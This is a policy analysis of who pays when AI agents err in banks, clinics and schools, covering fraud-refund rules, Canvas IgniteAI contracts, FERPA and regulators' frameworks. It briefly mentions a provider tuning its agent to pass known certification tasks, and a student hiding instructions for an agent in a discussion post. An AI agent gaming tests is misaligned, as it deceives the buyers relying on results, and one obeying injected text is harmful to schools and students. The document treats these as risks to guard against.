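British and EU law also divides losses between a bank and a licensed company that starts payments for its customers. After an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was responsible. This arrangement is a sensible model for outside agents, because the customer doesn't have to find out whose software failed. It doesn't cover unlicensed providers, however, and they may have no money to pay.

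#### Extending the British fraud scheme

Britain has another model for payments that customers are tricked into authorising. The customer's bank must usually reimburse her, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank pays half the cost. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud against agents similarly, although regulators have not announced any plan to do so.

Suppose a forged invoice leads a customer's agent to send £6,000 to a criminal. Under the existing split, the two payment firms would pay £3,000 each, apart from any small excess the bank charges the customer. But the scheme may not apply, because it covers customers whom criminals have deceived, and this customer may never have seen the invoice. A regulator could easily fix that by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

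The bigger problem is that the agent's provider would pay nothing, even if a better filter would have caught the hidden text. If the provider had to cover half the loss, it would pay £3,000 and each payment firm £1,500. The provider would then have a reason to improve the filter, and the receiving firm would still have a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts. Freshfields recommends that payment firms consider agreeing to share risks with agent developers. Such contracts could have a similar effect, but only with developers who are willing to sign, so banks would still need a rule for the others.

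A 50:50 split makes little sense when an agent makes a mistake. If it pays the honest water company too much, the company's bank has done nothing wrong and the company can return the money. The £85,000 cap limits each claim but not the total, so if a faulty update exposed 5,000 customers to a fraud that cost each of them £1,000, the payment firms would owe £5 million. Freshfields says agents' speed and scale could leave payment firms with significant losses.

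| What went wrong | US consumer account | UK consumer account |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own assistant pays the wrong amount | Bank corrects the error | Bank refunds a payment the customer did not consent to |
| Customer's agent exceeds her instructions | Probably her loss until she tells the bank to stop the agent | Depends on the limits she agreed with the bank |
| Thief steals the agent's access | Usually her loss up to $50 or $500 | Usually her loss up to £35, unless she was grossly negligent |
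| Forged invoice deceives the agent | Unsettled | Fraud scheme may cover it |

### Should the deployer answer for whatever its agent does?

These rules leave some people without compensation, particularly when nobody was provably careless. A simpler rule would make the deployer pay for any harm its agent causes, without proof of fault. The case for it can be set out in five steps:

1. The deployer decided to use the agent and gave it its permissions.
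2. The deployer benefits from the agent's work.
3. The person affected usually can't tell whether the model, the surrounding software or the deployer's settings caused the error.
4. The deployer can prevent the error, or pass the cost to someone who can.
5. A deployer answers for its employees' mistakes, and should not escape by replacing them with software.

The first three steps are mostly sound for a bank. It chose the assistant, it saves money on staff, and its customers can't see the logs. A student can't investigate a wrong grade either, but her school may have had less choice about using the tool. A learning platform might turn on automatic grading for every customer, and a small school can't easily move its courses elsewhere in the middle of term.

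The fourth step faces a similar objection. A provider can change an agent overnight, and the deployer may learn about it only from complaints. The usual reply is that the deployer can recover its costs afterwards through indemnity or contribution. An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover someone else's losses. Even without such a promise, the deployer may have a legal right to contribution, which lets it recover part of a payment from others who share the blame. Both depend on evidence of what went wrong and on the provider still being in business. They also work much better for a bank with a legal department than for a school that accepted the provider's standard terms.

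The comparison with employees is the weakest step. An employer is generally liable for harm an employee causes at work only if the employee was at fault. If a careful nurse gives a drug and the patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction, the hospital is not normally liable. A stricter rule for agents could discourage clinics from adopting safer tools. Suppose physicians make five harmful errors in every thousand renewals, and patients can prove negligence in one of them. If an agent makes two and the clinic has to pay for both, replacing the physicians would double the clinic's compensation bill even though the agent harmed three fewer patients.

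A better rule would make the deployer pay for an agent's action whenever the same action would have been negligent if a competent person had taken it. A nurse who renewed a blood thinner without checking for a blood test would be at fault, so the clinic would pay if its agent did the same. The patient would not need to explain how the model works or prove that a manager was careless. AB 316 doesn't go this far. It removes one defence, but the claimant must still prove her case against the company.

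This rule wouldn't suit personal agents, because no institution decided to use them. It would be harsh to hold an ordinary customer responsible for her agent's mistakes as though she were a bank supervising its staff. The provider knows far more than she does about how the agent fails and can spread the cost across all its users, so it should normally compensate her when the agent makes a mistake that a competent human assistant would have avoided.

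#### Insurance

Deployers who can't control a risk or afford a large loss usually buy insurance. Professional and general liability policies may cover an agent's mistakes, but many were written before anyone considered whether they would. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A school or clinic that assumes its old policy covers a new agent should therefore check the wording at renewal.

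Some insurers sell specific cover for AI errors, but they have little claims history from which to set prices. Car insurers can predict roughly how many claims they will receive in a year because accidents mostly happen independently, whereas one bad update to an AI tool could produce claims from every clinic that uses it at once. Insurers will probably respond with limits, exclusions and demands for evidence such as logs and tests. Those demands could help a small school, which has little power to get test results from a provider, because its insurer may have more.

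### Who should pay for a known rate of error

If a bank's AI assistant takes 10,000 actions a month and gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes ten errors. At an average of £200 each, they cost £2,000 a month. The provider could prevent them with extra checks costing £500 a month, or the bank could have staff review every action for £3,000 a month.

The cheapest solution is for the provider to add the checks, which cost £500 a month and save £2,000, for a net saving of £1,500 across all parties. The bank's review would cost £1,000 more than the errors it prevents. Economists call the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and argue that the law should generally put the loss on that party.

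A well-known negligence test from the American judge Learned Hand leads to a similar result. Under this test, a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The provider is careless by this standard, and the bank is not. But if the customers could claim only from the provider, each would have to pursue a company she had never dealt with to recover about £200, and few would bother. It is more practical for the bank to refund them and recover the money from the provider.

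The contract between the bank and the provider then determines whether the provider has a reason to act.

| Arrangement | Who pays each month | Does the provider add the checks? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear their own losses | Customers: £2,000 | No | £2,000 |
| Bank refunds customers and can't recover anything | Bank: £2,000 | No, unless the bank pays for them | £2,000 |
| Bank refunds customers and recovers everything | Provider: £500 for the checks | Yes | £500 |
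| Bank refunds customers and recovers up to £400 a month | Bank: £1,600; provider: £400 | No, because £400 is less than £500 | £2,000 |

The last arrangement leaves the errors in place because paying £400 in compensation is cheaper for the provider than spending £500 on the checks. A cap on the provider's liability therefore has to be higher than the cost of preventing the errors, or the provider has no reason to prevent them.

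The bank could also solve the problem without an indemnity by paying the provider to add the checks. If it would otherwise lose £2,000 a month, any monthly price below that would leave it better off. A large bank could probably negotiate this quickly, but a school with one licence among thousands could not. The provider might still be able to build the checks once and use them for every customer.

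The provider's checks are unlikely to catch everything. If they prevent 80% of the errors, the remaining losses are £400 a month, and reviewing every action makes even less sense. Even a targeted review can stop being worthwhile once the provider adds its checks. Suppose the bank can review the riskiest tenth of actions for £300 a month, and these contain 60% of the errors. Before the provider adds its checks, the review prevents £1,200 of losses a month. Afterwards it prevents only £240, so the bank would lose £60 a month by continuing.

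The average loss can also mislead. Ten errors that average £200 might be nine losses of £20 and one of £1,820, and the bank should look for what distinguishes the large one. In a clinic, one wrong renewal in ten thousand might cause a fatal bleed. For drugs with that risk, the clinic may need both the provider's checks and the physician's review, and an indemnity large enough to cover a death.

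## What buyers should require

A clinic that wants an indemnity from its supplier has to get it into the contract. Schools depend on their contracts even more, because education has the least law of the three sectors. No American regulator approves a learning platform's agent before a school district switches it on. If the district wants test results or advance notice of new features, it usually has to ask for them.

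Many schools have barely started on this work. OSSE (2026), the education office of Washington, DC, found in a February survey that just 45% of the city's local education agencies had a policy on how staff may use AI. To buy an agent safely, a school also needs somebody to read the terms, test the product and decide who may turn it on.

### Contracts for software that waits for instructions

Instructure's *Services Order Form* (2018) shows what a school bought before AI agents. Instructure offered Canvas and a video tool to a special-education cooperative in Illinois, for 500 users at $7,000 a year. It agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep the service available 99.9% of the time. If availability fell short, the cooperative could claim a credit of about $17.50 for each hour below the target, up to about $583 a year. Instructure also agreed to protect the cooperative's data and to install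 its general updates at no extra charge.

These terms suit a website, whose main risks are downtime and data leaks. If an agent moves the deadline in the wrong course, Canvas is still online and the data is secure, so the cooperative has no claim under either promise. Instructure warranted that features might change but would not "materially degrade", and a new power to act would hardly count as degradation. It offered an indemnity only for intellectual property claims. It capped its liability for almost everything else at the last twelve months' fees, and the contract excluded all indirect losses.

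Instructure's *Order Form for Galveston Independent School District* (2026), dated 3 June, also doesn't mention AI. It prices Canvas for 6,700 users at $190,414 over three years. Unless the Texas district has negotiated its own terms, Instructure's online terms apply, and anything the district prints on its purchase order has no effect. The price is based on "Typical Use", and Instructure may charge more if the district's users exceed the average. An agent can make far more requests than a teacher clicking through menus, so a district should ask whether those requests count toward its usage.

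The law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that many companies run agents under contracts written for passive software. The supplier typically disclaims responsibility for accuracy, and the customer may have no right to suspend the agent or see its logs.

### How a district acquires an agent

Suppose a district signed a three-year Canvas contract in 2024. The district hadn't sought an agent, but in January 2026 Instructure offered one to existing customers. The IgniteAI Agent can carry out a multi-step task from a single prompt, using more than 500 Canvas APIs, the connections that let software read or change things in Canvas. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026), only administrators could use it at first, and both the feature and the permission to use it were off by default. American customers could try it free until 30 June (Instructure, *IgniteAI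 Agent for Canvas*).

An administrator turns the agent on in a settings menu. The school board that approved the contract might never hear about it, because the district hasn't bought anything new.

On Monday 2 March, Instructure gave the agent the ability to post announcements to several courses at once. It had put the feature in its test environment on Friday 27 February, so a district that wanted to try it before release had one weekend.

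Teachers could get access from 11 March. Five days later, Instructure added a note that the administrators' permission was now on by default, so that teams could start without waiting for "manual setup or access approvals". The feature stayed off until somebody enabled it. But a district that relied on separate approvals for the feature and for each group of users lost the second unless it changed the setting back.

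Later that month, Instructure improved the screen where users approve an action. It shows a draft of the action and where it will take effect, and asks for confirmation before overwriting existing content. This safeguard is useful, but it arrived about two weeks after teachers could first use the agent.

To keep the agent after the free period ended, a district had to pay for Canvas Next, a higher Instructure tier that includes it. By then, some teachers would have built the agent into their routines, and a board that had never chosen to adopt it would have to decide whether to remove it.

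At each step, a district needs to settle who decides, who hears about it and what to test. One reasonable arrangement would be:

| Step | Who decides | Who must know | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or renew the contract | School board | Purchasing, IT and privacy staff | Whether the terms cover actions as well as data |
| Let administrators try the agent | A named senior official | The board and all administrators | Bulk changes in copied courses with invented students |
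| Give teachers access | Superintendent, after a pilot | Teachers, students and parents | Teachers' most common requests, including vague ones |
| Allow a new action | The same senior official | Teachers whose courses it can change | The new action, and every task that failed before |
| Pay after the free period | School board | Everyone who uses the agent | Errors and time saved during the pilot |

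Colleges have made different choices about Canvas's AI features. Ithaca College's *Canvas and AI Guidelines* (2026) require IT staff to check each feature against the college's agreement with Instructure and record the decision. Approved features stay off until a teacher turns them on for a course, and volunteers try new ones first where possible. The listed criteria include privacy, teaching value and environmental responsibility, but not how often a tool completes a task correctly. University of Colorado Boulder's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview* describes a three-month trial of selected features with teachers who opted in. According to Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026), the university didn't offer the agent to teachers or administrators.

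### What the provider promises about the agent

A superintendent who wants to assure parents that software won't change a grade needs a commitment in the contract, because Instructure can edit a help page at any time. Instructure's own pages also make it hard to establish exactly what its IgniteAI Agent can do. *What IgniteAI Agent Can’t Do* states that the agent won't modify grades in the Gradebook and can't yet run complex tasks in bulk. But the January release notes listed bulk actions among its uses for administrators, and *How do I enable and disable the IgniteAI Agent as an admin* describes it as helping to manage grades. These descriptions may not conflict, since "manage" could mean looking grades up, and a simple bulk action may not count as a complex one.

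The legal terms don't help either. Instructure's *IgniteAI Features Supplement* (2025) took effect about two months before the agent appeared and does not mention actions. In it, Instructure advises customers to have a person review all output, disclaims liability for the "outputs or processes" of its generative features, and says customers use them at their own risk. Instructure has since issued another AI supplement, so a district should find out which version applies to its contract.

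The *Additional Service Terms* (2026) of D2L, which makes the rival platform Brightspace, do cover actions. They make a school responsible for every action that it or its users request, authorise, approve or enable, and require it, where the law allows, to indemnify D2L against other people's claims about those actions. D2L doesn't warrant that an action will match the instructions, and it accepts no liability during a free trial. These terms are much clearer than Instructure's, but they leave the school with nearly all the risk. A buyer therefore has to check who bears the risk under a clause on actions, as well as whether the contract has one.

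### What student-privacy law adds

Under FERPA, a school normally needs consent before it shares a student's records with an outside company. Most learning platforms rely on an exception for "school officials", which can include contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets three conditions. The company must:

1. perform a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees;
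2. be under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains education records;
3. follow FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on.

Schools usually put these conditions into a privacy agreement. A standard agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium (2025), which helps schools share such documents, puts the provider's use of student data under the district's "direct control and supervision". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway* defends the school official exception as legally sound, provided that schools impose the contracts and controls it requires.

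Direct control over records gives a school only partial control over an agent. If the agent emails one student's grades to another student's parents, the school may have broken FERPA. But if the agent closes a quiz a day early, it has used the records for the school's own purposes and shown them to nobody else, so the privacy conditions are probably satisfied, and they give the students who missed the quiz no remedy.

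Enforcement is also slow and indirect. Parents and students can't sue a school under FERPA, and Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the Department of Education's ultimate sanction is to withhold federal money. After hackers got into Canvas in spring 2026, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) told its maker, Instructure, that FERPA violations had "likely occurred". The department asked for records of how the company reviews system changes, and for its policies on AI risks. A district could sensibly ask for both before signing a contract.

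State guidance mostly concerns how staff and students use AI. OSSE's model policy for Washington, DC, puts grading student work in a "yellow" category that needs extra safeguards, but states that it does not give guidance on procurement. Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) calls for risk tiers and a safety review when AI supports student services such as counselling. Both ideas would also work well for agents. Oregon Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for K-12 Schools* links to advice on prompts, chatbots and reviewing tools, but does not mention agents or contracts.

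### Nine terms for an agent

A district that wants an agent should ask for nine things.

The first requirement is notice of new actions, which should stay off until the district approves them. Sixty days' notice would be enough for the district to run a test during term. The provider should write to a named person, because people may not read release notes. It should also give notice before changing the model. In March 2026, the Canvas agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Instructure), which Anthropic had released in October 2024. A newer model would probably be more capable, but it would make different mistakes, and the district's old test results would no longer apply. The district can also use the notice period to check whether the tool's legal status has changed.

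The contract also needs a list of permitted actions. "Course management" is too vague, and a list of 500 APIs would be too long to check. A district could let the agent extend a deadline, require a teacher's approval before it messages a class, and forbid it from shortening a deadline or changing a grade. Some business software already works this way. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* describes settings that let users of the desktop version choose, for each operation, full access, read-only access or a confirmation each time. By contrast, the Canvas permission described in Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent* simply lets an administrator use the agent.

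The agent should have only the access its task requires. Instructure limits the agent to what its user may do, which is a good start. But a district administrator may be able to change every course, and an agent moving one deadline needs access to only one. Narrower access would also limit the damage if a student hid instructions for the agent in a discussion post.

The district should also require test results for its own tasks. It could collect 300 real requests from last term and have the provider run them on copies of its courses. If none produced a serious error, the district could be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors on similar requests was below 1%. The test should include awkward cases, such as two courses with the same name or a student who is entitled to extra time. The provider should share the failures as well as the score, because a district may tolerate a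 badly formatted page but not a lost assignment.

The district should have its own copy of the agent's logs. Instructure's *How do I view my conversation history in IgniteAI Agent* shows that users of the Canvas agent can delete their past conversations. Instructure may keep other records, but a district investigating a complaint shouldn't have to rely on a chat history that the person under investigation can erase. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* describes a business product that records every action, the agent that took it and the user who asked for it. A school could reasonably ask for the same records.

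A stop control has to work while the agent is acting. The contract should state who can use it, how quickly the agent must halt and what happens to half-finished work. The Canvas agent can't continue if the user leaves the page. Instructure calls this a current limitation, but it also keeps a person nearby. If Instructure removes the limitation, a teacher could start a long task and go home, so the district would need notice of that change as well.

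Providers should have to report an agent's wrong actions as well as stolen data. After the Canvas breach, state laws required Instructure to tell schools which users and what data the hackers had reached (McDonald Hopkins' *The Instructure Canvas incident*). Orange County, a Florida district, had enough information to warn families, and it temporarily turned off access to Canvas, according to Education Week (2026). If an update made an agent close quizzes early in forty districts, breach laws would probably not apply, because nobody would have gained unauthorised access to data. Buyers should therefore require the provider to warn every customer with the same version within a fixed time, such as 72 hours.

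An indemnity should make the provider pay when its model or software is at fault, and leave the district responsible for actions the district should not have allowed. If the provider caps its liability at the fees paid, an AI agent provided at no charge adds new ways to cause a loss without raising the cap. Setting a fixed minimum for the cap would solve this.

Finally, buyers should require terms for ending the contract. The cooperative in Illinois had three months to export its content when it left. An agent's customer also needs the provider to cancel the agent's credentials, list any unfinished tasks and hand over the logs. The customer should be able to drop the agent without losing the platform, and should know before a free trial begins what the price will be afterward.

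All nine promises have to cover the provider's suppliers. Instructure sells the Canvas agent, Amazon's cloud service runs it, and Anthropic made the model. Fournier and Łodzikowski (2026), in *Addressing the Reality Gap*, point out that safety obligations in education apply to both the model and the software around it, and that different companies may supply the two. The district has a contract only with Instructure, so it needs Instructure to take responsibility for Amazon and Anthropic as well.

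### What governments, hospitals and banks ask for

Other buyers have more detailed rules, although most predate widespread use of agents. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda to federal agencies. M-25-21, on using AI, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight where AI is a main basis for decisions or actions with significant effects. M-25-22, on buying AI, restricts vendors from training commercial models on government data and directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor. It also calls for vendors to give notice before they add new AI features to a service already under contract. The district with the 2024 contract had no such term. Neither memorandum has separate rules for agents, but both use a legal definition of AI that includes "an intelligent software agent".

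The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026 that would require contractors to report AI incidents within 72 hours. School districts don't have to follow any of these federal documents, but they can copy the wording.

The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers logs, human oversight, technical documentation and cybersecurity. A school could use it for an assistant that evaluates students' work. But the clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract and contain no special terms for agents.

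Britain's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement tell public bodies to define the problem before choosing a product, but they predate agents of this kind. Its newer safety standards for generative AI in schools mostly concern what a product shows pupils and how it affects them. Australia's government has model clauses for buying AI systems and for suppliers who use AI to deliver a service. The Australian report on multi-agent systems covers agents at length, but it is a guide to risks and controls rather than a contract.

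The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to find out how a vendor tested a tool, check it in their own setting, keep monitoring it and report safety problems confidentially. This is good advice for the renewal tool, but a hospital would have to extend it, because testing whether the tool recommends the right drug won't reveal whether it sends the order twice.

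Banks have the most complete rules. Joint guidance from the American banking agencies in 2023 covers planning, supplier selection, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. It doesn't mention agents, but its provisions on audit rights, subcontractors, indemnities and exit include much of what a school needs. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required many such terms in financial firms' technology contracts since January 2025. The OCC's November framework addresses agents but doesn't supply contract terms.

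A bank that buys a bill-paying agent would therefore already have most of the nine terms and would need to add a list of permitted actions and notice of new ones, while a school district would have almost none of the terms in place.

### Buyers with little bargaining power

One objection is that a small district can't negotiate with a large provider. Clifford Chance concedes that customers who buy off-the-shelf tools may not get special terms. A week of legal work isn't worthwhile for a provider when a cooperative pays only $7,000 a year, and the cooperative's own lawyer might cost more than the software.

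Schools already have a way round this for privacy. Under a "General Offer of Privacy Terms", a provider offers other schools the same privacy terms it agreed with one school. Wilson Language Training (2026), which sells reading programmes, based a privacy agreement in Colorado on one it had with an Ohio district, adding a section for Colorado law. The second district did not have to negotiate the whole agreement again. The method is not limited to privacy, so a group of districts could draft an agent schedule with the nine terms and ask providers to sign it once.

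Shared purchasing can also get buyers better terms, but it doesn't guarantee them. Galveston's order form cites a contract with OMNIA, a large purchasing cooperative, but still applies Instructure's online terms by default. The cooperative TIPS doesn't typically accept a vendor's terms on behalf of its members. Universities have got more out of shared purchasing. According to its *Canvas Terms of Use*, Emory University uses Canvas under a contract negotiated through the Internet2 consortium, with specific protections for privacy and intellectual property. In Britain, Chest publishes a model Canvas licence that Instructure has to use with certain institutions. The banking agencies likewise suggest that banks may gain from negotiating as a group.

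In September 2026 two teachers' unions obtained something similar from Microsoft. K-12 Dive reports that from 1 November, any American school district can add a set of AI safety and privacy terms to its Microsoft contract without renegotiating it. Microsoft may not sell student or teacher data or train AI on it. Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* (2026) adds that Microsoft's AI products may not make decisions in schools without human oversight. It is less clear whether moving a due date counts as a decision, and a list of permitted actions would make that clearer.

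Microsoft was the only company to have signed at the time, so the terms don't cover a district that uses the Canvas agent. The unions want OpenAI and Anthropic to sign next, according to *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). The announcement came a week after New York City declared a one-year moratorium on AI in its public schools. A provider has more reason to agree to terms when its largest customers are willing to buy nothing.

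### Who checks the provider's answers

Even a district that gets all nine terms may not be able to tell whether the provider keeps them. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, notes that teachers often can't know whether their lesson plans or their students' data will train the next model. A checklist can make this worse, because a buyer who receives forty confident answers may stop asking questions. Instructure's *AI Nutrition Facts* describes helpful labels that set out how each AI feature works and uses data, but the company selling the feature writes them.

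Independent certification is the usual answer, but existing certificates cover only part of the problem. Australia and New Zealand already share a scheme, Safer Technologies for Schools, that assesses products' security and privacy so that each school doesn't have to. A security audit examines how a company protects its systems, and certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages its AI work, but neither shows that an agent will act correctly, for example by moving the right deadline.

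A certificate for agents would have to be based on tests of what the agents do. The certifier could keep a practice school with invented students, have each agent attempt several hundred tasks there, and publish the failures. The certificate would name the exact version tested and would lapse when the provider changed the model or added an action the agent could take. If a full test cost $50,000 and 500 districts shared the expense, each would pay $100, far less than a day of testing by its own staff would cost.

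Certifiers have an incentive to be lenient if the provider pays them and can switch to another. Purchasing groups could avoid this by choosing and paying the certifier themselves. They should also spot-check the results, because a provider that knows the practice tasks can tune its agent to pass them. A certificate can't cover a district's own settings, so somebody still has to check which administrators can use the agent and in which courses.

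A district that can't get good terms or a trustworthy test still controls the settings. It can leave the agent off, as Boise State did, or limit it to a few staff whose accounts can access only a few courses.

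## Whether existing sector rules are enough

A school district that negotiates its own terms for an AI agent does work that regulators largely do for banks. Regulators, industry groups and researchers disagree about how many of these terms should be set by law. Some think existing law covers agents. Others would amend each sector's rules or write one framework for all sectors. There is also a case for granting agents temporary permissions and writing permanent rules once there is evidence. Governments often combine these approaches, but each has weaknesses.

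### Applying the law that already exists

The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) oversee competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications in Britain. On 30 October 2026 they published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), a trade news report, quotes the statement's central point, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

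On 16 November the regulators followed this with a letter to ministers (DRCF), which announces no new rules. KBY Technologies reports that the regulators expect companies to check before launch whether their agent needs authorisation, and to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms firms that make deals with agent providers keep all their duties to customers who use the agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that some companies had not approached all of them early or openly.

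The banking industry made a fuller case for this approach a year earlier, in UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025). UK Finance, which represents about 300 firms, argues that British financial rules already provide a strong foundation because they mostly don't depend on the technology a firm uses. "Agentic AI" has no agreed definition, and a rule built on today's definition could miss next year's products or cover harmless ones. UK Finance therefore warned regulators against issuing guidance too early and asked them to work through real examples with firms.

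The same document lists many questions that existing law leaves open. Firms don't know who is liable when one agent's error spreads through a chain of others, or how much human oversight regulators expect. They also don't know whether a customer who uses an agent is more likely to count as grossly negligent under the British fraud scheme, which could mean she is refused a refund. Banks might settle that question privately with regulators, but customers need a published answer.

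UK Finance also makes exceptions to its own advice. It wants regulators to review some payment rules, and to consider setting out what information banks should get from the technology companies they buy from. Both changes would help its members. The regulators have in any case published guidance since then. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that the competition regulator set out practical steps for businesses in March, and in November the FCA explained when an agent may need a licence.

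### Do duties carry over to agents?

The main argument for relying on existing law has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal duties attach to outcomes, such as a correct payment or a safe prescription.
2. An agent changes the means of reaching an outcome, but not the outcome itself.
3. Therefore the duties carry over to agents without new rules.

Existing sector rules work well for many duties. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes them an explanation whether a clerk or an AI agent made the decision. A school that sends a student's records to the wrong parent has disclosed them either way. Rules that presume a human actor are harder to apply to agents.

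Britain's two-element check for authenticating payments, for example, is meant to reduce fraud, but it requires proof that an AI agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. A regulator could rewrite the rule to require that outcome instead of prescribing how to achieve it. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), a plan for the payments industry published in March, describes a similar change for contactless cards, which gives firms more flexibility over payment limits. But this approach would still require amending the authentication rule, so the example supports people who want to change sector rules.

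Someone who prescribes without a licence breaks the law even if the prescription is perfect. Existing law would therefore prohibit the renewal tool from prescribing by itself, which is why Utah had to relax its rules for Doctronic. A ban may be the right policy, but the legislators who wrote these laws were thinking of unqualified people and never compared an agent with a tired physician.

A clinic might try to comply by putting a physician's name on every renewal. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. It uses the term "agentic debt" for what builds up as agents displace the points where people would normally use their judgement. An existing duty can therefore still be met formally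 after the safeguard it was meant to provide has gone.

The claim that an agent leaves the outcome unchanged fails when students must submit their own work. Essays and quizzes are meant to show what a student can do, and an essay written by an agent doesn't show that, even if it is word for word what the student would have written. Existing rules are still enough, because a rule that requires a student's own work forbids using an agent just as it forbids paying a friend. British exam boards already treat AI misuse as a form of malpractice. Colleges may want to state the rule more clearly, but their main problem is enforcing it.

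The argument also assumes that each duty falls on an identifiable person or organisation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and found that accountability rules typically assume responsibility can be traced to a specific person, professional or well-defined tool. If a clinic's scheduling agent, a supplier's triage agent and an insurer's agent together decide how soon to see a patient, each organisation has duties but possibly none of them controls the result. British regulators say the deployer remains responsible, which is clear when there is one deployer but less helpful when there are three, or when the person who set up the agent is an ordinary customer.

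It is therefore much clearer that existing law applies to agents than that it is enough, and the regulators seem to recognise this. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the DRCF acknowledged in a blog post that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control.

### Amending each sector's rules

Regulators who know a field can change the few rules that don't fit and leave the rest alone. In its March plan, the FCA said it would work with the Treasury on modernising payments regulation, but it committed only to considering whether agent payments need new or different rules.

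The FCA has made more progress with variable recurring payments, which already let British customers give capped permission to move money between their own accounts. It has helped the industry set up a company to extend these permissions to low-risk uses such as utility bills and payments to government. The extended permissions are not specific to AI, but they are almost exactly what the bill-paying assistant needs. The payments run on open banking, which more than 16 million people and businesses used in 2025. Extending a permission that customers and banks already understand may help agent payments more than a new law about agents would.

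The FCA's Mills Review considered how AI could change retail finance in the longer term. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the regulator is incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work and plans to test how firms use AI. This approach is faster than waiting for new legislation, but it can't fix problems caused by existing legislation.

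Medical device law may need larger changes. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, sort AI systems by how many kinds of task they perform and how many patients they handle. Programs that predict low blood pressure in one patient or rank all the patients in a unit by risk fit current law well. Broader systems that summarise records, suggest diagnoses and propose task lists could fit if regulators updated the law.

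Current law fails for what Freyer and colleagues call orchestrating AI, which coordinates other software and devices across a whole hospital unit. Such a system might read the bedside monitors, start a diagnostic program, trigger a scan, alert the staff and write up the notes. The researchers could not assign it a risk class under American or European law. Device law provides for approving individual products, but this system's behaviour depends on which products it combines and when.

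Some researchers would keep separate approvals for the medical components and regulate the layer that coordinates them as its own system. An independent AI might supervise that layer, with records showing who is responsible if the supervisor misses an error, and a way for people to override both. These proposals are untested because nobody has approved a coordinating system yet, and the researchers found no studies of agents in intensive care.

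By this reasoning, the renewal tool doesn't need a new kind of device law, because it has one narrow purpose. The difficulty would begin if a hospital connected it to software that orders blood tests and books appointments, and let an agent choose which to use. Amendments focused on such combinations would leave most single-purpose tools under rules that already work.

People in British health care broadly want the rules on AI to change. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a call for evidence on AI regulation received 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. Critics of the rules are probably more likely to respond, so the share across the whole field may be lower.

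The best reason to amend sector rules is that sector regulators understand the harm an agent can do in their field. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* argues that federal regulation would suit medical AI better than general AI laws passed by individual American states, and proposes new voluntary routes through the FDA. Sector regulators may not understand the agents themselves, however, and the paper adds that the FDA will need more software engineers.

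### One framework for every sector

The same few models, with the same weaknesses, such as prompt injection, run inside banks, clinics and schools. If three regulators each write their own rules on logs and permissions, they do the same work three times, and a provider that sells to all three sectors has to follow three versions. Sector regulators may also have little authority over the company that built the model. A general framework can apply to that company, and it covers fields that have no strong regulator.

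The EU AI Act is the most ambitious example, with common duties on logs, oversight and incident reports for uses it classes as high-risk. Singapore chose a voluntary approach. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, asks any organisation that deploys agents to:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy;
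- make people meaningfully accountable, including through checkpoints where they approve actions;
- use technical controls such as testing and monitoring;
- give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

A school could use this list tomorrow, but nothing happens to a school or provider that ignores it.

An American proposal would instead cover consumers' personal agents in many fields. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says the draft AI AGENT Act would require agents with access to things like email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" in shopping, social media, personal finance and travel. This resembles the loyalty that human agents owe their clients. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't allocate the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. A duty of loyalty doesn't settle who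 bears that loss, because a loyal agent can still pay the wrong company by mistake.

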